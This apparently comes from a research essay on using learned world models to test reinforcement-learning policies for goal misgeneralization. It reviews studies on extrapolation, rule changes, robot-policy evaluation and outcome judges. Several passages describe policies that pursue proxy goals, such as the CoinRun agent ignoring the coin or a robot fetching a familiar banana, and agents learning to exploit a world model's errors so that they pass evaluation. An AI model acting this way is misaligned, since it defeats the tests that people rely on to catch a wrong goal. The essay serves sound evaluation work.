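$$e = \frac{1}{N|T|} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{t \in T} \left| v_t^i - \hat v_t^i \right|.$$

The results for the rolling ball are below. The first row gives the error that remains when the same program measures velocity in the true videos.

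| Video | Error within the trained range | Error outside it |
|---|---|---|
| True video | 0.0099 | 0.0104 |
| Model with 89.5 million parameters | 0.0138 | 0.3583 |
| Model with 310 million parameters | 0.012 | 0.427 |
| Stable Video Diffusion, fine-tuned on the balls | 0.0505 | 0.9081 |

The largest of these purpose-built models was almost perfect within the trained range, but its error was about 36 times as large outside it. More training data didn't reliably reduce the error outside the range. As the training set for the 89.5-million-parameter model grew from 30,000 videos to 300,000 and then 3 million, that error fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358. A larger model, with 456 million parameters, did no better.

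The tokenizer can't have caused these errors, though it did cause the wrong walls in the mazes. Kang and colleagues used a tokenizer pretrained on ordinary images and video. Encoding and decoding the true videos raised the error for the rolling ball only to 0.0105.

Stable Video Diffusion is an open model trained on a large collection of internet video, so its result suggests that training on broad data doesn't solve the problem either. However, it was also the worst model within the trained range, which Kang and colleagues attribute to the difference between internet videos and plain coloured balls.

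A model's accuracy on missing values depends on where they lie relative to the trained ones. When Kang and colleagues trained a model only on speeds of 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4, balls that started at a speed in between drifted toward one of the trained speeds. Narrowing the gap fixed most of these errors. In collisions, the model handled missing pairs of speeds well if trained pairs surrounded them, and badly if they lay outside the trained range. A tester who wants enemies at twice their usual speed would therefore do better to include some even faster ones in the world model's training data.

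New combinations of familiar objects gave better results. Kang and colleagues tested these in PHYRE, a simulator in which balls, bars, jars and sticks fall and collide. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, which makes 70 possible sets. They reserved ten sets for testing. Ten people judged whether each generated video looked physically wrong.

| Model | Sets in training | Judged wrong, familiar sets | Judged wrong, new sets |
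|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million parameters | 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million parameters | 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million parameters | 60 | 2% | 10% |
| 89.5 million parameters | 60 | 3% | 24% |

Each set had 100,000 videos, so the amount of data grew with its variety. But the model trained on six sets was already good at those six, so a shortage of videos probably wasn't the problem. Kang and colleagues conclude that the variety of combinations matters more than the amount of data, which seems right.

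The 10% figure still makes the results look slightly better than they are, because the judges had no true video for comparison and would have passed a plausible but incorrect outcome. Many of the remaining errors were objects that vanished or changed shape, which are worse than a slightly wrong speed in a test for a wrong goal.

### Copying the nearest case

Kang and colleagues think that outside the trained range their models imitate the most similar training video instead of applying a law. In their clearest experiment, a model trained only on videos of fast balls was given videos of slow ones to continue. When all the training balls rolled to the right, the slow balls sped up. When the training set also included mirror images, some slow balls rolling right turned around and rolled left. No law of motion would produce that reversal, but a model that imitates the closest training video might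 well produce it by matching a mirrored one.

Other experiments tested which features a model preserves when it sees a combination absent from its training data. Kang and colleagues trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then gave it the opening frames of a video with a blue ball. The ball immediately became a blue square. Red squares likewise became red balls, and the shape changed in all 1,400 tests. In 202 tests where the model could match its training data on colour or size but not both, it always kept the colour and changed the size. Comparisons of every pair of features ranked them, from most to least likely to be preserved, as colour, size, velocity and shape.

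The order may reflect how many pixels have to change. Recolouring a ball alters every pixel in it, while turning it into a square alters only the corners. Kang and colleagues tested this by replacing the square with a ring, which differs from a ball in many more pixels. The model then no longer always preserved colour over shape, and a red ring could turn into either a red ball or a blue ring.

This could spoil a test like the one Langosco and colleagues ran, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. In the training levels, every yellow goal was a line. If a world model trained on those levels matched objects by colour, it might turn the gem into a line, and the policy would no longer face the intended choice. That is a guess, because Kang and colleagues' training videos included both shapes and both colours.

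A model can avoid copying if its structure includes some mechanics. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How the World Evolves*, built a model that reduces each frame to a set of coordinates $s$. From the first three frames it calculates a velocity $\dot s$ and an acceleration $\ddot s$, and then it updates them step by step:

$$\ddot s_{t-2} = \ddot s_{t-3} + f_\theta, \qquad \dot s_{t-1} = \dot s_{t-2} + \ddot s_{t-2}, \qquad \hat s_t = \hat s_{t-1} + \dot s_{t-1}.$$

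The network supplies only $f_\theta$, the change in acceleration, so a ball at an unfamiliar speed keeps that speed unless the network's output changes it. An ordinary video model, by contrast, must have learned to keep the speed constant.

Li and colleagues trained this model and a standard video model on five kinds of motion in Kang and colleagues' simulator. The standard model's position error rose from 0.086 within the trained range to 0.592 outside it, while the new model's error rose only from 0.050 to 0.068. After training only on red balls moving right, the new model could even predict the path of a blue square moving left.

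These results come from single training runs on scenes with one or two simple objects. The model also doesn't take actions as input, so it couldn't predict a CoinRun jump, which starts when the policy selects a jump action. Neither team varied gravity. In principle, Li and colleagues' model could estimate weaker gravity from its three opening frames if they show something falling.

### Video models in 2026

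The models in these experiments are tiny by current standards, so larger ones might not have the same problem. *Apple-π* (2026) tested eleven models, including commercial ones, on 400 mechanics videos from simulators, laboratories and the internet. Labels in the first frame give the relevant quantities, such as an object's mass or the strength of gravity. Some tasks require the model to read these labels or choose the right formula. The task closest to what a world model does is generating the motion that follows.

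On a scale from 0 to 1, the best video model, Seedance 2.0, scored 0.473 overall but only 0.315 for generating motion. Google's Veo 3.1 scored 0.160 for motion. Two image generators with stronger language understanding, GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, had the highest overall scores, about 0.70. They scored about 0.41 for motion, even though they had to draw only a few frames. They could usually choose the correct law but had much more trouble following it from frame to frame.

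The motion score combines pixel accuracy, overlap with the true position and velocity error, so 0.315 doesn't mean that 31.5% of the videos were right. *Apple-π* also doesn't separate familiar values from unfamiliar ones, which would require knowing the training data, so it can't confirm that these models fail specifically at extrapolation. But many of its scenes are ordinary, such as a ball rolling down a slope, and the models got those wrong too.

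Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *PhysWeep*, come closer to repeating Kang and colleagues' experiment. They asked three open video generators for specific physical values, either by supplying frames of an object already moving under the chosen value or by supplying a single frame and a text prompt naming the conditions, such as the Moon or Jupiter. A program then tracked the object in the generated video and worked out the value from its path.

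Two of the three generators did not reproduce the requested physical values. The text prompts for CogVideoX's videos of a thrown ball specified gravity between 5 and 15 m/s², a range that includes Earth's. The gravity in the videos depended on the random seed, which determines the noise from which generation starts, and hardly at all on the prompt. In DynamiCrafter's videos, balls bounced with almost no loss of energy, regardless of the bounciness requested. The measurements seem sound, since the program used to make them recovered gravity almost perfectly from simulated videos.

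Khanbayov and Kurban also checked whether the errors matched copying from the nearest training case or a single default value, such as the Earth's gravity. Neither explanation fitted, because the wrong value varied from seed to seed. An average over many seeds would hide this variation. The tests used plain artificial scenes, which are probably unlike anything in the generators' training data. Fewer than half of DynamiCrafter's videos contained motion regular enough to measure.

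Kang and colleagues' main finding therefore still holds for ordinary video models, as far as anyone has tested it directly. Li and colleagues reproduced it in 2026, and neither more data nor a larger network has eliminated the problem. Kang and colleagues' explanation, that models copy the nearest case, is less secure because models evidently get values wrong in other ways too. Genie 4 came out after *Apple-π*, and its more realistic physics may have improved results for everyday scenes.

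*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) found that the internal states of video models distinguish physically plausible videos from implausible ones, even when the models' own videos break the same laws. So some of the failure may come from how the models generate video rather than from what they have learned.

### Learning a new rule by watching

A changed rule is a different problem, because extending a pattern from the old data gives the wrong answer. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether people and AI models can work out the rules of an unfamiliar world and notice when one changes. Its benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small worlds made of coloured grid cells. Some resemble Atari games or board games, and others imitate activities and processes such as building sandcastles or plant growth.

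The player first explores a world with no reward and no time limit, and can start over. It then takes a test in one of three forms, for a total of 129 tasks.

- In masked-frame prediction, the player watches a sequence with parts hidden and chooses the missing piece of the last frame from six options.
- In planning, the player has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.
- In change detection, one rule changes during play, and the player has to identify the first moment when this shows.

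Warrier and colleagues define that moment exactly. Let $o'_{0:t}$ be what the player has observed up to step $t$ in the changed world, and $P$ the probability of observing it in the original world after the same actions $a_{1:t}$. The change becomes visible at

$$t^* = \min \{\, t \ge 1 : P(o'_{0:t} \mid a_{1:t}) = 0 \,\},$$

the first step at which the original rules could not have produced what the player has seen. An answer of $t^*$ or one step earlier scores 1, anything earlier scores 0, and late answers get partial credit. An answer at twice the correct step still earns about 0.71.

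The definition is also useful for testing policies. If walls become permeable in CoinRun, $t^*$ is the step at which the character first passes through one. Until then, a world model with the old rule and one with the new rule would give the same rollout, so a test of the changed rule is useful only if the policy does something the rule affects.

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people and tested five AI models: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. People beat every model in every world and on all three kinds of test. Their scores were close to the maximum, while the models often failed. The models' scores rose steadily from the cheapest model to the most expensive in only 25 of the 43 worlds.

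The comparison favours people somewhat. Each model had one attempt at each problem, whereas the human score is the 80th percentile of twenty attempts. That percentile is intended to represent someone who was paying attention. The models date from 2025, and much more capable ones have replaced them, so the size of the gap is out of date.

Even after recognizing that what they saw contradicted the rules they had learned, the models often kept predicting from the old rules. They also experimented less than people, who spent about an eighth of their actions starting over and another eighth waiting to see what would happen. Every model spent less than 7% on the two combined.

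These were language models reading grids as text. A Dreamer or Genie model has no comparable way to reason about a contradiction. Dreamer's weights don't change during a rollout, so frames that show a new rule can affect its predictions only through its memory, and training on the old rule didn't require it to use its memory that way.

### Describing the rules in words

A tester could try to explain a new rule to the model in words if showing it is difficult. Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions*, modified DreamerV3 so that it reads a short manual for each game of MESSENGER. The player moves around a 10-by-10 grid to collect a message from one character and deliver it to another while avoiding an enemy. The manual might describe the ferry chasing the player as an enemy and the researcher who doesn't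 move as the goal.

LED-WM's encoder matches each character to the sentence that describes it, using the character's symbol and whether the character is moving toward or away from the player. It then puts the information from that sentence at the character's position in the grid. The rest of the model works much like DreamerV3.

In one version of the game, every training level had one character that chased the player, one that fled and one that stood still. With new manuals but the same mix of movements, LED-WM's trained policy won 96.6% of games. When the mix changed, for instance to three chasers, it won 51.6%. A rival method without a world model won 76% of those games, so the difficulty of the task alone can't explain LED-WM's lower win rate.

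Training on more varied movement seems to help. In a related set of games, where training included several mixes of movement, LED-WM scored 1.16 on the hardest tests, which combined new mixes with new roles, and 1.31 on tests that only put familiar characters in new groups. An earlier language-reading world model scored at most 0.62 on the hardest tests, even though it learned from expert demonstrations.

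Those results describe the policy, which can succeed even if the world model makes mistakes. As a more direct test, Nguyen and Lee used the world model to generate games from unfamiliar manuals and trained the policy further on them. If the generated games were accurate, the policy should have improved in the real ones. Its score rose only from 1.448 to 1.451 in the version with a familiar mix of movements. In a harder version with five characters, it rose from −0.11 to −0.01, which is within the variation between runs. They report no result from this test for the version where the mix of movements was new.

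LED-WM also has no decoder, so a tester couldn't watch its rollouts. Its manuals only reassign familiar roles and movements. Every game still has a message to deliver and an enemy to avoid, and no training manual describes enemies as harmless or the message as worthless. A sentence in a manual can select a behaviour the model has already learned to associate with similar words, but there is no evidence that it can introduce a rule the model has never encountered.

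### Rules written as code

Some world models are computer programs rather than neural networks, and a tester can change their rules directly. AutumnBench's worlds are programs of this kind, written in a small language called Autumn. In one of them, the player searches for hidden treasure with a sensor and clicks on a cell to uncover it. This line handles a click on the third treasure, which starts out hidden:

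```
(on (clicked t3) (= t3 (updateObj t3 "revealed" true)))
```

When the player clicks the treasure, the program marks it as revealed, and another line draws revealed treasures in gold and hidden ones in black. To make clicking useless, the tester changes one word:

```
(on (clicked t3) (= t3 (updateObj t3 "revealed" false)))
```

The treasure now stays black no matter how often the player clicks on it. The sensor still works and the arrow keys still move it, because other lines of code control them. This is like a key that no longer opens a door, and the new rule holds as long as the program runs.

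Finer changes need more care. Replacing `true` with `(<= (tdist t3) 1)` would make a click reveal the treasure only when the sensor is on the same cell or next to it. But clicking a revealed treasure when the sensor is farther away would then hide it again, which the tester probably didn't intend but could discover by reading the code.

People wrote the Autumn programs, but a language model can also write such a program from recorded play. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) describes Pinductor, which does this for environments the agent can see only in part. The language model receives ten recordings, a description of the task and a list of what a state can contain, such as the agent's position and the object it is carrying. It writes functions for how an episode starts, how actions change the state, what the agent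 observes and what earns reward.

Pinductor then tests the program against the recordings. It keeps many guesses about the parts of the state that the agent couldn't see, runs each one forward, and compares the predicted observations with the recorded ones. It then gives the language model a list of the worst mismatches, and the model revises its code. Agents that planned with the resulting programs performed about as well as agents trained with DreamerV3 on up to 330 times as many episodes. The test environments included grid worlds, Minesweeper and a block-stacking game.

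Code would also show whether a model of CoinRun ends the level at the coin or at the spot in front of the end wall. A tester could read the rule in the program and correct it if necessary, whereas a neural network's weights wouldn't show which rule it had learned. A language model writing the code would probably choose the coin anyway, because its training data describes many games. The same prior knowledge could mislead it in a game with strange rules, and Six and colleagues found that Pinductor did worse when they withheld meaningful information about the environment.

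Writing a world model as a program sacrifices visual realism. The largest Autumn world is 25 cells across, and none has more than 12 colours. Pinductor needs symbolic observations, so it can't start from a camera image. A CoinRun policy that takes pixels as input couldn't act in such a world unless someone added code to draw CoinRun's own artwork, which would come close to rebuilding the game. For a kitchen robot, the program would have to describe how cloth folds and water pours, which video models were supposed to make unnecessary.

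A compromise is to compute what happens with a program and render it with a video model. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, lists simulating motion before rendering it among the current ways of adding physics to video generators. The tester could then edit the rule in the program and still give the policy realistic pictures. The rendered video might not match what the program specified, so the tester would have to compare the two.

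### Whether a prompt can change a rule

A text prompt to Genie 3 or Genie 4 can include a rule, but the model may not apply it. The prompt "on the Moon" could produce a grey landscape and slow, floating jumps only because the two occur together in Moon footage. The result would be right, but it wouldn't show that the model can apply lunar gravity to a CoinRun level.

Describing the conditions in words has mostly not helped other models. In Khanbayov and Kurban's tests, it had almost no effect on how the ball fell in CogVideoX's videos. Kang and colleagues added a written description of the balls' starting state to the opening frames. This made no difference within the trained range and clearly increased the error outside it, perhaps because the model had associated particular wordings with particular training videos. LED-WM is the main exception, but it learned from games whose manuals reliably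 described how the characters would behave, and internet videos seldom come with a statement of the rules.

Genie 4 might do better than a plain video generator, because the language model that plans its events could predict what should happen under a rule, such as a door staying shut, and prompt that outcome at the right moment. This is speculation, since none of the studies above tested a Genie model.

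The survey recommends testing a model by keeping the starting state fixed, changing one action or physical value, and checking both that the outcome changes as it should and that everything unrelated stays the same. The *CRONOS* benchmark (2026) similarly varies the camera angle, the background, and the type and appearance of an object. Another benchmark, *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026), contains 2,832 variations on simulated scenes, each of which deletes, moves or resizes one object or changes its mass. Changing the mass doesn't alter the opening picture, so a model that receives only that picture can't get both versions right.

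For Genie, a tester could start from a picture of a character holding a key in front of a locked door and send the same actions under two prompts that differ only in whether keys open doors. Each prompt would need many runs because of the seed effect that Khanbayov and Kurban found. If the door opens equally often under both prompts, the prompt has not changed the rule. If the door stays shut only under the prompt that says keys don't open doors, the tester should lead the character to a second door, since the model may have applied the instruction once and then gone back to letting keys open doors.

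## Whether a policy behaves in the rendered world as in the real one

Even if a world model draws the coin in the right place and applies the right rules, a policy may act differently in the rendered game than in the real one. Policies can react to details that a person watching the rollout would not notice. In *POLARIS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues ran leading robot policies in photorealistic reconstructions of real rooms. The remaining flaws, such as slightly wrong lighting and missing shadows between objects, looked negligible to people but considerably changed how the policies performed.

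No published study seems to have run the obvious experiment, which is to take a CoinRun policy known to ignore the coin, run it inside a learned world model with the coin moved, and compare its path with the one it takes in the real game. Langosco et al. and Armstrong et al. both moved the coin in the game itself. The nearest evidence comes from robotics, where researchers run the same policies both inside a world model and on a real robot or in a conventional simulator.

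Some of these comparisons don't test how the policy reacts to generated frames. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), the world model received one opening image and the full sequence of actions a policy had chosen, then had to show the result. Across six policies with 90 trials each, the predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones. But the policies never saw a generated frame, so this is evidence about the model's dynamics, not about how a policy behaves inside it. Testing that behavior requires the policy to choose each action from the frames the model has just generated.

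*WorldModelGym*, a benchmark from the AI company Reka, compares how well a trained policy performs when it sees real frames and when it sees a world model's predictions. The policy first plays in the real environment as usual and earns an average reward of $R_1$. It then plays again seeing only the model's predicted frames, while each of its actions goes to both the model and the real environment. Its average reward from the real environment in this second run is $R_2$, and the ratio $R_2/R_1$ is the share of its performance that the policy keeps. All 125 tasks, including 49 Atari games, are in their standard form.

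A tester could use the same procedure on CoinRun with the coin moved, but should compare the policy's paths instead of its rewards, because a policy that ignores the coin may score about the same in both runs. The test requires a real level with the coin in the middle, so it is useful mainly for checking the world model.

### Edited scenes in Veo

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (December 2025) is the most relevant robotics study because its team rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects and ran the policies there too. The team further trained Veo 2, a general video generator from Google, on recordings of robots handling objects. The model takes the current image and a sequence of future robot poses, and generates the frames that follow. The robot has four cameras, so the team tiled their views into one image and had the model predict all four together.

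The study first tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy in ordinary scenes. The policies attempted five tasks with a two-armed robot, such as putting a snack bar into the top pocket of a lunch bag. The tests used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and some instructions had typing errors or were in another language. Each run lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether the robot had succeeded. Across ordinary and edited scenes, the study included more than 1,600 trials on real robots.

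The team used two measures of agreement. Let $R_i$ be the real success rate of policy $i$ and $\hat R_i$ the predicted one, for $n$ policies. The mean maximum rank violation is

$$
\mathrm{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{1\le j\le n}\,|R_i-R_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(\hat R_i<\hat R_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big].
$$

For each policy, this finds the wrongly ordered rival whose real success rate is furthest away, records the difference, and averages these differences. A perfect ranking scores 0. The other measure is the Pearson correlation,

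$$
r = \frac{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)(\hat R_i-\bar{\hat R})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat R_i-\bar{\hat R})^2}},
$$

where bars denote averages. It is 1 if the predicted rates lie exactly on a rising straight line when plotted against the real ones. In ordinary scenes, the model ranked the eight policies accurately and the correlation was strong, but the predicted success rates were lower than the real ones.

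For the edited scenes, an image-editing model changed only the overhead camera's picture, and another version of Veo 2 generated matching views for the other three cameras. The team made four types of change and tested five policies on each.

| Type of change | What the team added | Predicted effect on the strongest policy | Comparing the five policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small distraction | a soft toy 3–4 inches in size | among the smallest | strong agreement with reality |
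| Large distraction | a soft toy 10–12 inches in size | among the smallest | strong agreement with reality |
| Background | a red, green or blue cloth | larger | strong agreement with reality |
| Object | an unfamiliar object to pick up | largest | hard to tell apart, since all mostly failed |

For the strongest policy, the rank violation across the types of change was 0.06 and the correlation was 0.86. With four conditions, the violation would also be 0.06 if the model swapped two whose real success rates differed by 12 points and ordered the rest correctly, so the ordering was good. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it is calculated from so few conditions.

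The most interesting result for goal misgeneralization is how the policy failed with new objects. The team edited a pink kitchen brush into a scene that contained a banana, and changed the instruction from putting the banana in a bowl to putting the brush there. The policy went for the banana. In many of its failures with new objects, it similarly moved competently towards something more familiar. It could have learned a proxy goal such as "fetch the object you know", though a policy that hasn't learned the word "brush" might do the same.

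The scene is a distinguishing configuration because the intended goal and the proxy require reaching towards different objects. It is also easy for the world model to render, since the only motion is an arm moving through free space. However, the study describes the move towards the banana only in generated video. It compares the real and generated runs by their success rates, so a real robot could have failed for a different reason.

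The world model did predict specific behaviour in the team's safety tests. The team used a language model to select scenes with a hazard that the robot could recognize only by combining the picture with the instruction. In the rendered scenes, the policy moved the gripper into a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. The robot did the same when the team staged both scenes with real props.

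These are examples of failures the study found, but it doesn't report how often it missed failures. A tester deciding whether to clear a policy for use needs that rate more than the examples. Estimating it would require staging scenes where the generated run looked safe and measuring how often the real robot misbehaved.

Veo also often gets contact with small objects wrong, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Its eight-second videos can show which object a robot reaches for, but they are too short for longer tasks such as tidying a kitchen. The predicted success rates are also low, so a sound policy could fail in Veo because of the model's errors.

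The study's new objects, which included a toy elephant, a teacup and a chequered pouch, were new to the policies, but Veo had probably learned about such things from its large collection of ordinary video. The study therefore shows that a world model trained on broad data can expose gaps in a policy trained on narrower data, but not that a model can render objects missing from its own training data. A Dreamer model trained only on the policy's experience would be much less able to render these objects.

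### Why a correct ranking is not a verdict

Engineers often want to know which of several policies is best, and a correct ranking is enough for that. Testing whether a policy has the wrong goal is harder, because it requires judging a single policy in a single configuration.

Suppose three CoinRun policies have all learned only to go right, but differ in how well they jump. With the coin halfway along, they hit it by accident in 60%, 45% and 30% of real levels. A world model wrongly puts the coin back by the end wall, where they collect it 90%, 70% and 50% of the time. The rank violation is 0 and the correlation is 1, both perfect scores. But the model has removed the coin placement that would have revealed the wrong goal, so the policy that jumps best appears to be excellent at collecting coins.

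High correlations can hide smaller errors too. In *DreamTrue* (2026), a baseline model's predicted success rates followed the line $y = 0.919x + 0.087$, where $x$ is the true rate. A policy that never succeeded would therefore have a predicted success rate of about 9%, mostly because the model showed failed grasps as completed ones. Further training brought the line close to $y = x$ and the rank correlation to 0.937, but the predicted rate for a given policy and task was still off by 7 percentage points on average, down from 13. The test used actions from recorded runs, so any errors in the policies' reactions would add to this.

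Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *WorldGym*, let policies react to the generated frames. WorldGym is a video world model that needs only one starting picture, and a vision-language model (one that takes both pictures and text) judges whether the robot did its task. The paper reports that success rates in the model correlate strongly with real ones and that relative rankings are preserved. Papernotes' *WorldGym*, a summary of the published paper, gives these averages over 17 tasks:

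| Policy | Success on the real robot | Success in WorldGym |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1-X | 18.5% | 15.5% |
| Octo | 20.0% | 23.8% |
| OpenVLA | 70.6% | 67.4% |

The averages are within four points of the real ones. But the ranking was easy to get right, because OpenVLA is far ahead of the others and the real difference between RT-1-X and Octo is too small to mean much. Task by task, the correlation falls to 0.78, which leaves about 40% of the variation unexplained. Some of that is chance, since each policy had only ten real trials per task. Errors on individual tasks partly cancel in an average, but they don't cancel in a test for a wrong goal, which depends on an individual task.

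Quevedo and colleagues also edited scenes in WorldGym, for example by placing a computer beside a carrot that the robot must pick up. According to Papernotes, added distractions cut OpenVLA's success from 67.4% to 39.4% and Octo's from 23.8% to 4.1%. OpenVLA also struggled to tell a carrot from an orange by shape, succeeding consistently only when the carrot was red. These results come from inside the world model, with no matching figures from a real robot. Kang and colleagues' small video models preserved colour much better than shape, so a tester would want to check whether the rendering, rather than the policy, had confused the shapes.

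An early draft of WorldGym reported a more worrying result. In simulated tasks, the model underestimated the success of an ordinary OpenVLA policy, which had supplied some of its training data. When the researchers added random noise to the policy's actions, making them unlike the actions in that data, the model overestimated the policy's success instead. With the least noise, it estimated a success rate of 50% when the true rate was 9%. With the most, it estimated 12% when the policy never succeeded.

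The model still put the three noise levels in the right order, which the draft presents as a strength. However, the ordinary policy averages about 67% in the simulator and 42% in the model, so a nearly useless policy scored slightly higher in the model than a good one. The uncertainty is large enough that this reversal could be chance, but the model clearly failed to reproduce the collapse in performance. The published version's abstract no longer mentions the overestimate. The later model may have fixed the problem, or the researchers may only have left the result out.

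A policy with a proxy goal doesn't move randomly, so the noise experiment is only a rough guide. It makes skilled, familiar movements in a situation where they no longer work. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, come closer to this case. They ran robot policies in seven world models and in the environments those models imitate, and one of their tests changes the position, orientation or size of something in the scene. They looked for pairs of similar scenes $x_i$ and $x_j$ between which a policy's true success rate drops, and compared the true drop with the one in the world model:

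$$
\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}} = S_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_i) - S_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_j), \qquad \Delta_{\mathrm{wm}} = S_{\mathrm{wm}}(x_i) - S_{\mathrm{wm}}(x_j),
$$

where $S$ is the success rate in the reference environment or the world model. In their opening example, a robot collects cloth in a basket. After someone moves the basket, the policy's true success rate collapses, but a world model can go on predicting a high one. On a set of simulated two-armed tasks called RoboTwin, 95.2% of the models' responses understated the change.

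This pattern is the most worrying one for a tester, because a policy that reaches for the basket's old position would fail in reality but pass in the model. The figure doesn't show why the models do this. They could be moving the basket back, showing the cloth landing in it even when the policy misses, or rendering the policy's inputs in a way that changes how it reacts.

These seven models misjudge how much a policy's success rate changes when an object is moved from its usual place, and they err in the direction that lets a faulty policy through. This also undermines a natural remedy for biased success rates, which is to run one policy with the object in each place and look only at the difference. Taking the difference would cancel the bias if Veo's predictions were always too low by about the same amount.

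The models also predicted inaccurately how policies fail. *WorldFailBench* separates planning failures, such as going for the wrong object, from execution failures, such as dropping the right one. On RoboTwin, the predicted frequencies of these failures were off by 16 to 34 points on average, depending on the model. A policy pursuing a proxy goal will often go for the wrong object, whereas dropping the right one shows a lack of skill. A world model that confuses the two therefore can't be used to reliably distinguish goal misgeneralization from incompetence, even if it gets the success rate right.

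Other teams also report inflated success. Yin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between real success rates and those in their play-trained model, but in weaker models, invented successes led to large errors. *ProWorld* (2026) adds simulated failures to the training data, which reduced invented successes in its own tests. It also predicts the robot's joint positions, because many policies take these as input and can't act properly on images alone.

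A simulator that matches the real world on one set of policies may not match it on another. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states or exploits an error in the model. A policy with a wrong goal is likely to visit new states in a distinguishing configuration because it continues past the point where a sound policy would stop, as the CoinRun character does when it runs past the coin.

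### Policies trained in the rendered world

If a policy learns a skill inside a world model and the skill works on a real robot, the model must resemble the real world in ways that matter to the policy. Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, tried this with WorldGym. They took an OpenVLA policy trained on human demonstrations and improved it by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts, with the vision-language model GPT-4o giving a reward for each completed task. For comparison, they trained another copy in SIMPLER, a conventional simulator built to resemble the same robot. Each policy then attempted each of four tasks 50 times in the real world.

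| Task | Demonstrations only | Then trained in SIMPLER | Then trained in WorldGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant in the sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

The eggplant results are strong evidence that behaviour can carry over from a generated world to a real one. WorldGym's training tasks didn't include these four, whereas SIMPLER's did. But a policy can learn a useful skill in training even if a fair number of its many imagined rollouts are wrong, while a tester needs the particular rollout with the moved object to be right.

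Sharma and colleagues also trained a policy on scenes with extra objects edited in, which raised its success rate from 74% to 78%. They measured this inside WorldGym, so it is weaker evidence than the real trials. They concede that the method doesn't work when the starting image is far from the world model's training data, and that policies may learn to exploit unrealistic physics in the model.

That last risk matters for Dreamer, whose policy normally trains inside the same model that a tester would want to use. Reka points out that such an agent adapts to its model's errors and learns to stay where they do little harm, so its imagined scores can remain high even though the model is unreliable. A tester should therefore run the finished policy in a second, separately trained world model. If both models learned from the same CoinRun levels, though, they could still share errors that come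 from the data, such as always placing the coin by the wall.

### Judging the outcome

This test requires judging whether the policy pursued the right goal. Dreamer's own reward predictor is the worst choice for this, although it is the most convenient because it assigns a reward to every imagined step.

In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin is always beside the end wall, so several rules fit the training rewards equally well. These rules give different rewards when the coin is halfway along the level. The table shows the reward each rule would give to a policy that jumps over the coin and runs to the wall, and to one that goes to the coin, which ends the level.

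| What the reward predictor has learned to reward | Policy that runs to the wall | Policy that goes to the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Touching the coin | 0 | 10 |
| Reaching the end wall | 10 | 0 |
| Touching a coin beside the end wall | 0 | 0 |

The test passes the faulty policy and fails the sound one under the second rule, and it fails both under the third. Both errors can occur even when the pictures have no flaws. The policy and its judge could have learned the same proxy from the same data, and the judge would then pass the behaviour the test was meant to catch.

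More rollouts or a larger reward predictor wouldn't solve this, so the judge has to get the goal from somewhere other than the training levels. The judge could be a person who knows the aim is to get the coin, a program that finds the coin and the character in each frame, or a vision-language model with written instructions.

In some robot systems, the world model also scores the outcomes it predicts. *1X World Model*, by Ho, Monas and colleagues, describes a model for humanoid robots that learned to predict a score for each state from examples labelled as successes or failures. If those examples come from homes where the laundry basket always stood in the same corner, the score could depend on the corner instead of the basket. Adding labelled examples with the basket elsewhere would fix that.

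Human scoring is the most trusted option but takes a lot of work. In *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation*, the video-generation company Runway collected over 16,000 ratings for 1,450 rollouts, with about ten people rating each, and found a correlation of 0.95 with real results across eight policies. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three people score each rollout on a scale that separates whether the outcome matches the real one from whether the video is physically believable. This is useful because a stable, realistic video can still show the wrong outcome. However, their annotators could compare each rollout with a recording of the real run, which a tester wouldn't have for a scene that hasn't been set up in the real world.

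Having people score the rollouts doesn't make up for bad rendering either. Jain and colleagues tried this with Ctrl-World, an open video world model, and objects changed so badly during contact that the rollouts were difficult to score accurately.

Vision-language models judge runs much faster than people do. GPT-4o was the judge in WorldGym, GPT-5 judged the replayed runs in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, and *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) repeated WorldGym's 17 tasks with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. But Sharma and colleagues warn that such a judge can report successes that didn't happen, and a policy trained on its verdicts learns from those mistakes. Runway and the GPT-5 study both report high correlations. Because they used different world models, comparing their results doesn't show whether people or machines judge better.

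How the judge is set up may matter as much as which judge is chosen. In the Claude Opus 5.5 experiment, as in WorldGym's released code, the judge receives only frames 0, 20 and 40 of a rollout. Those frames may be enough to show whether an eggplant ended up in a basket, but the judge could easily miss a CoinRun character jumping over the coin between two of them.

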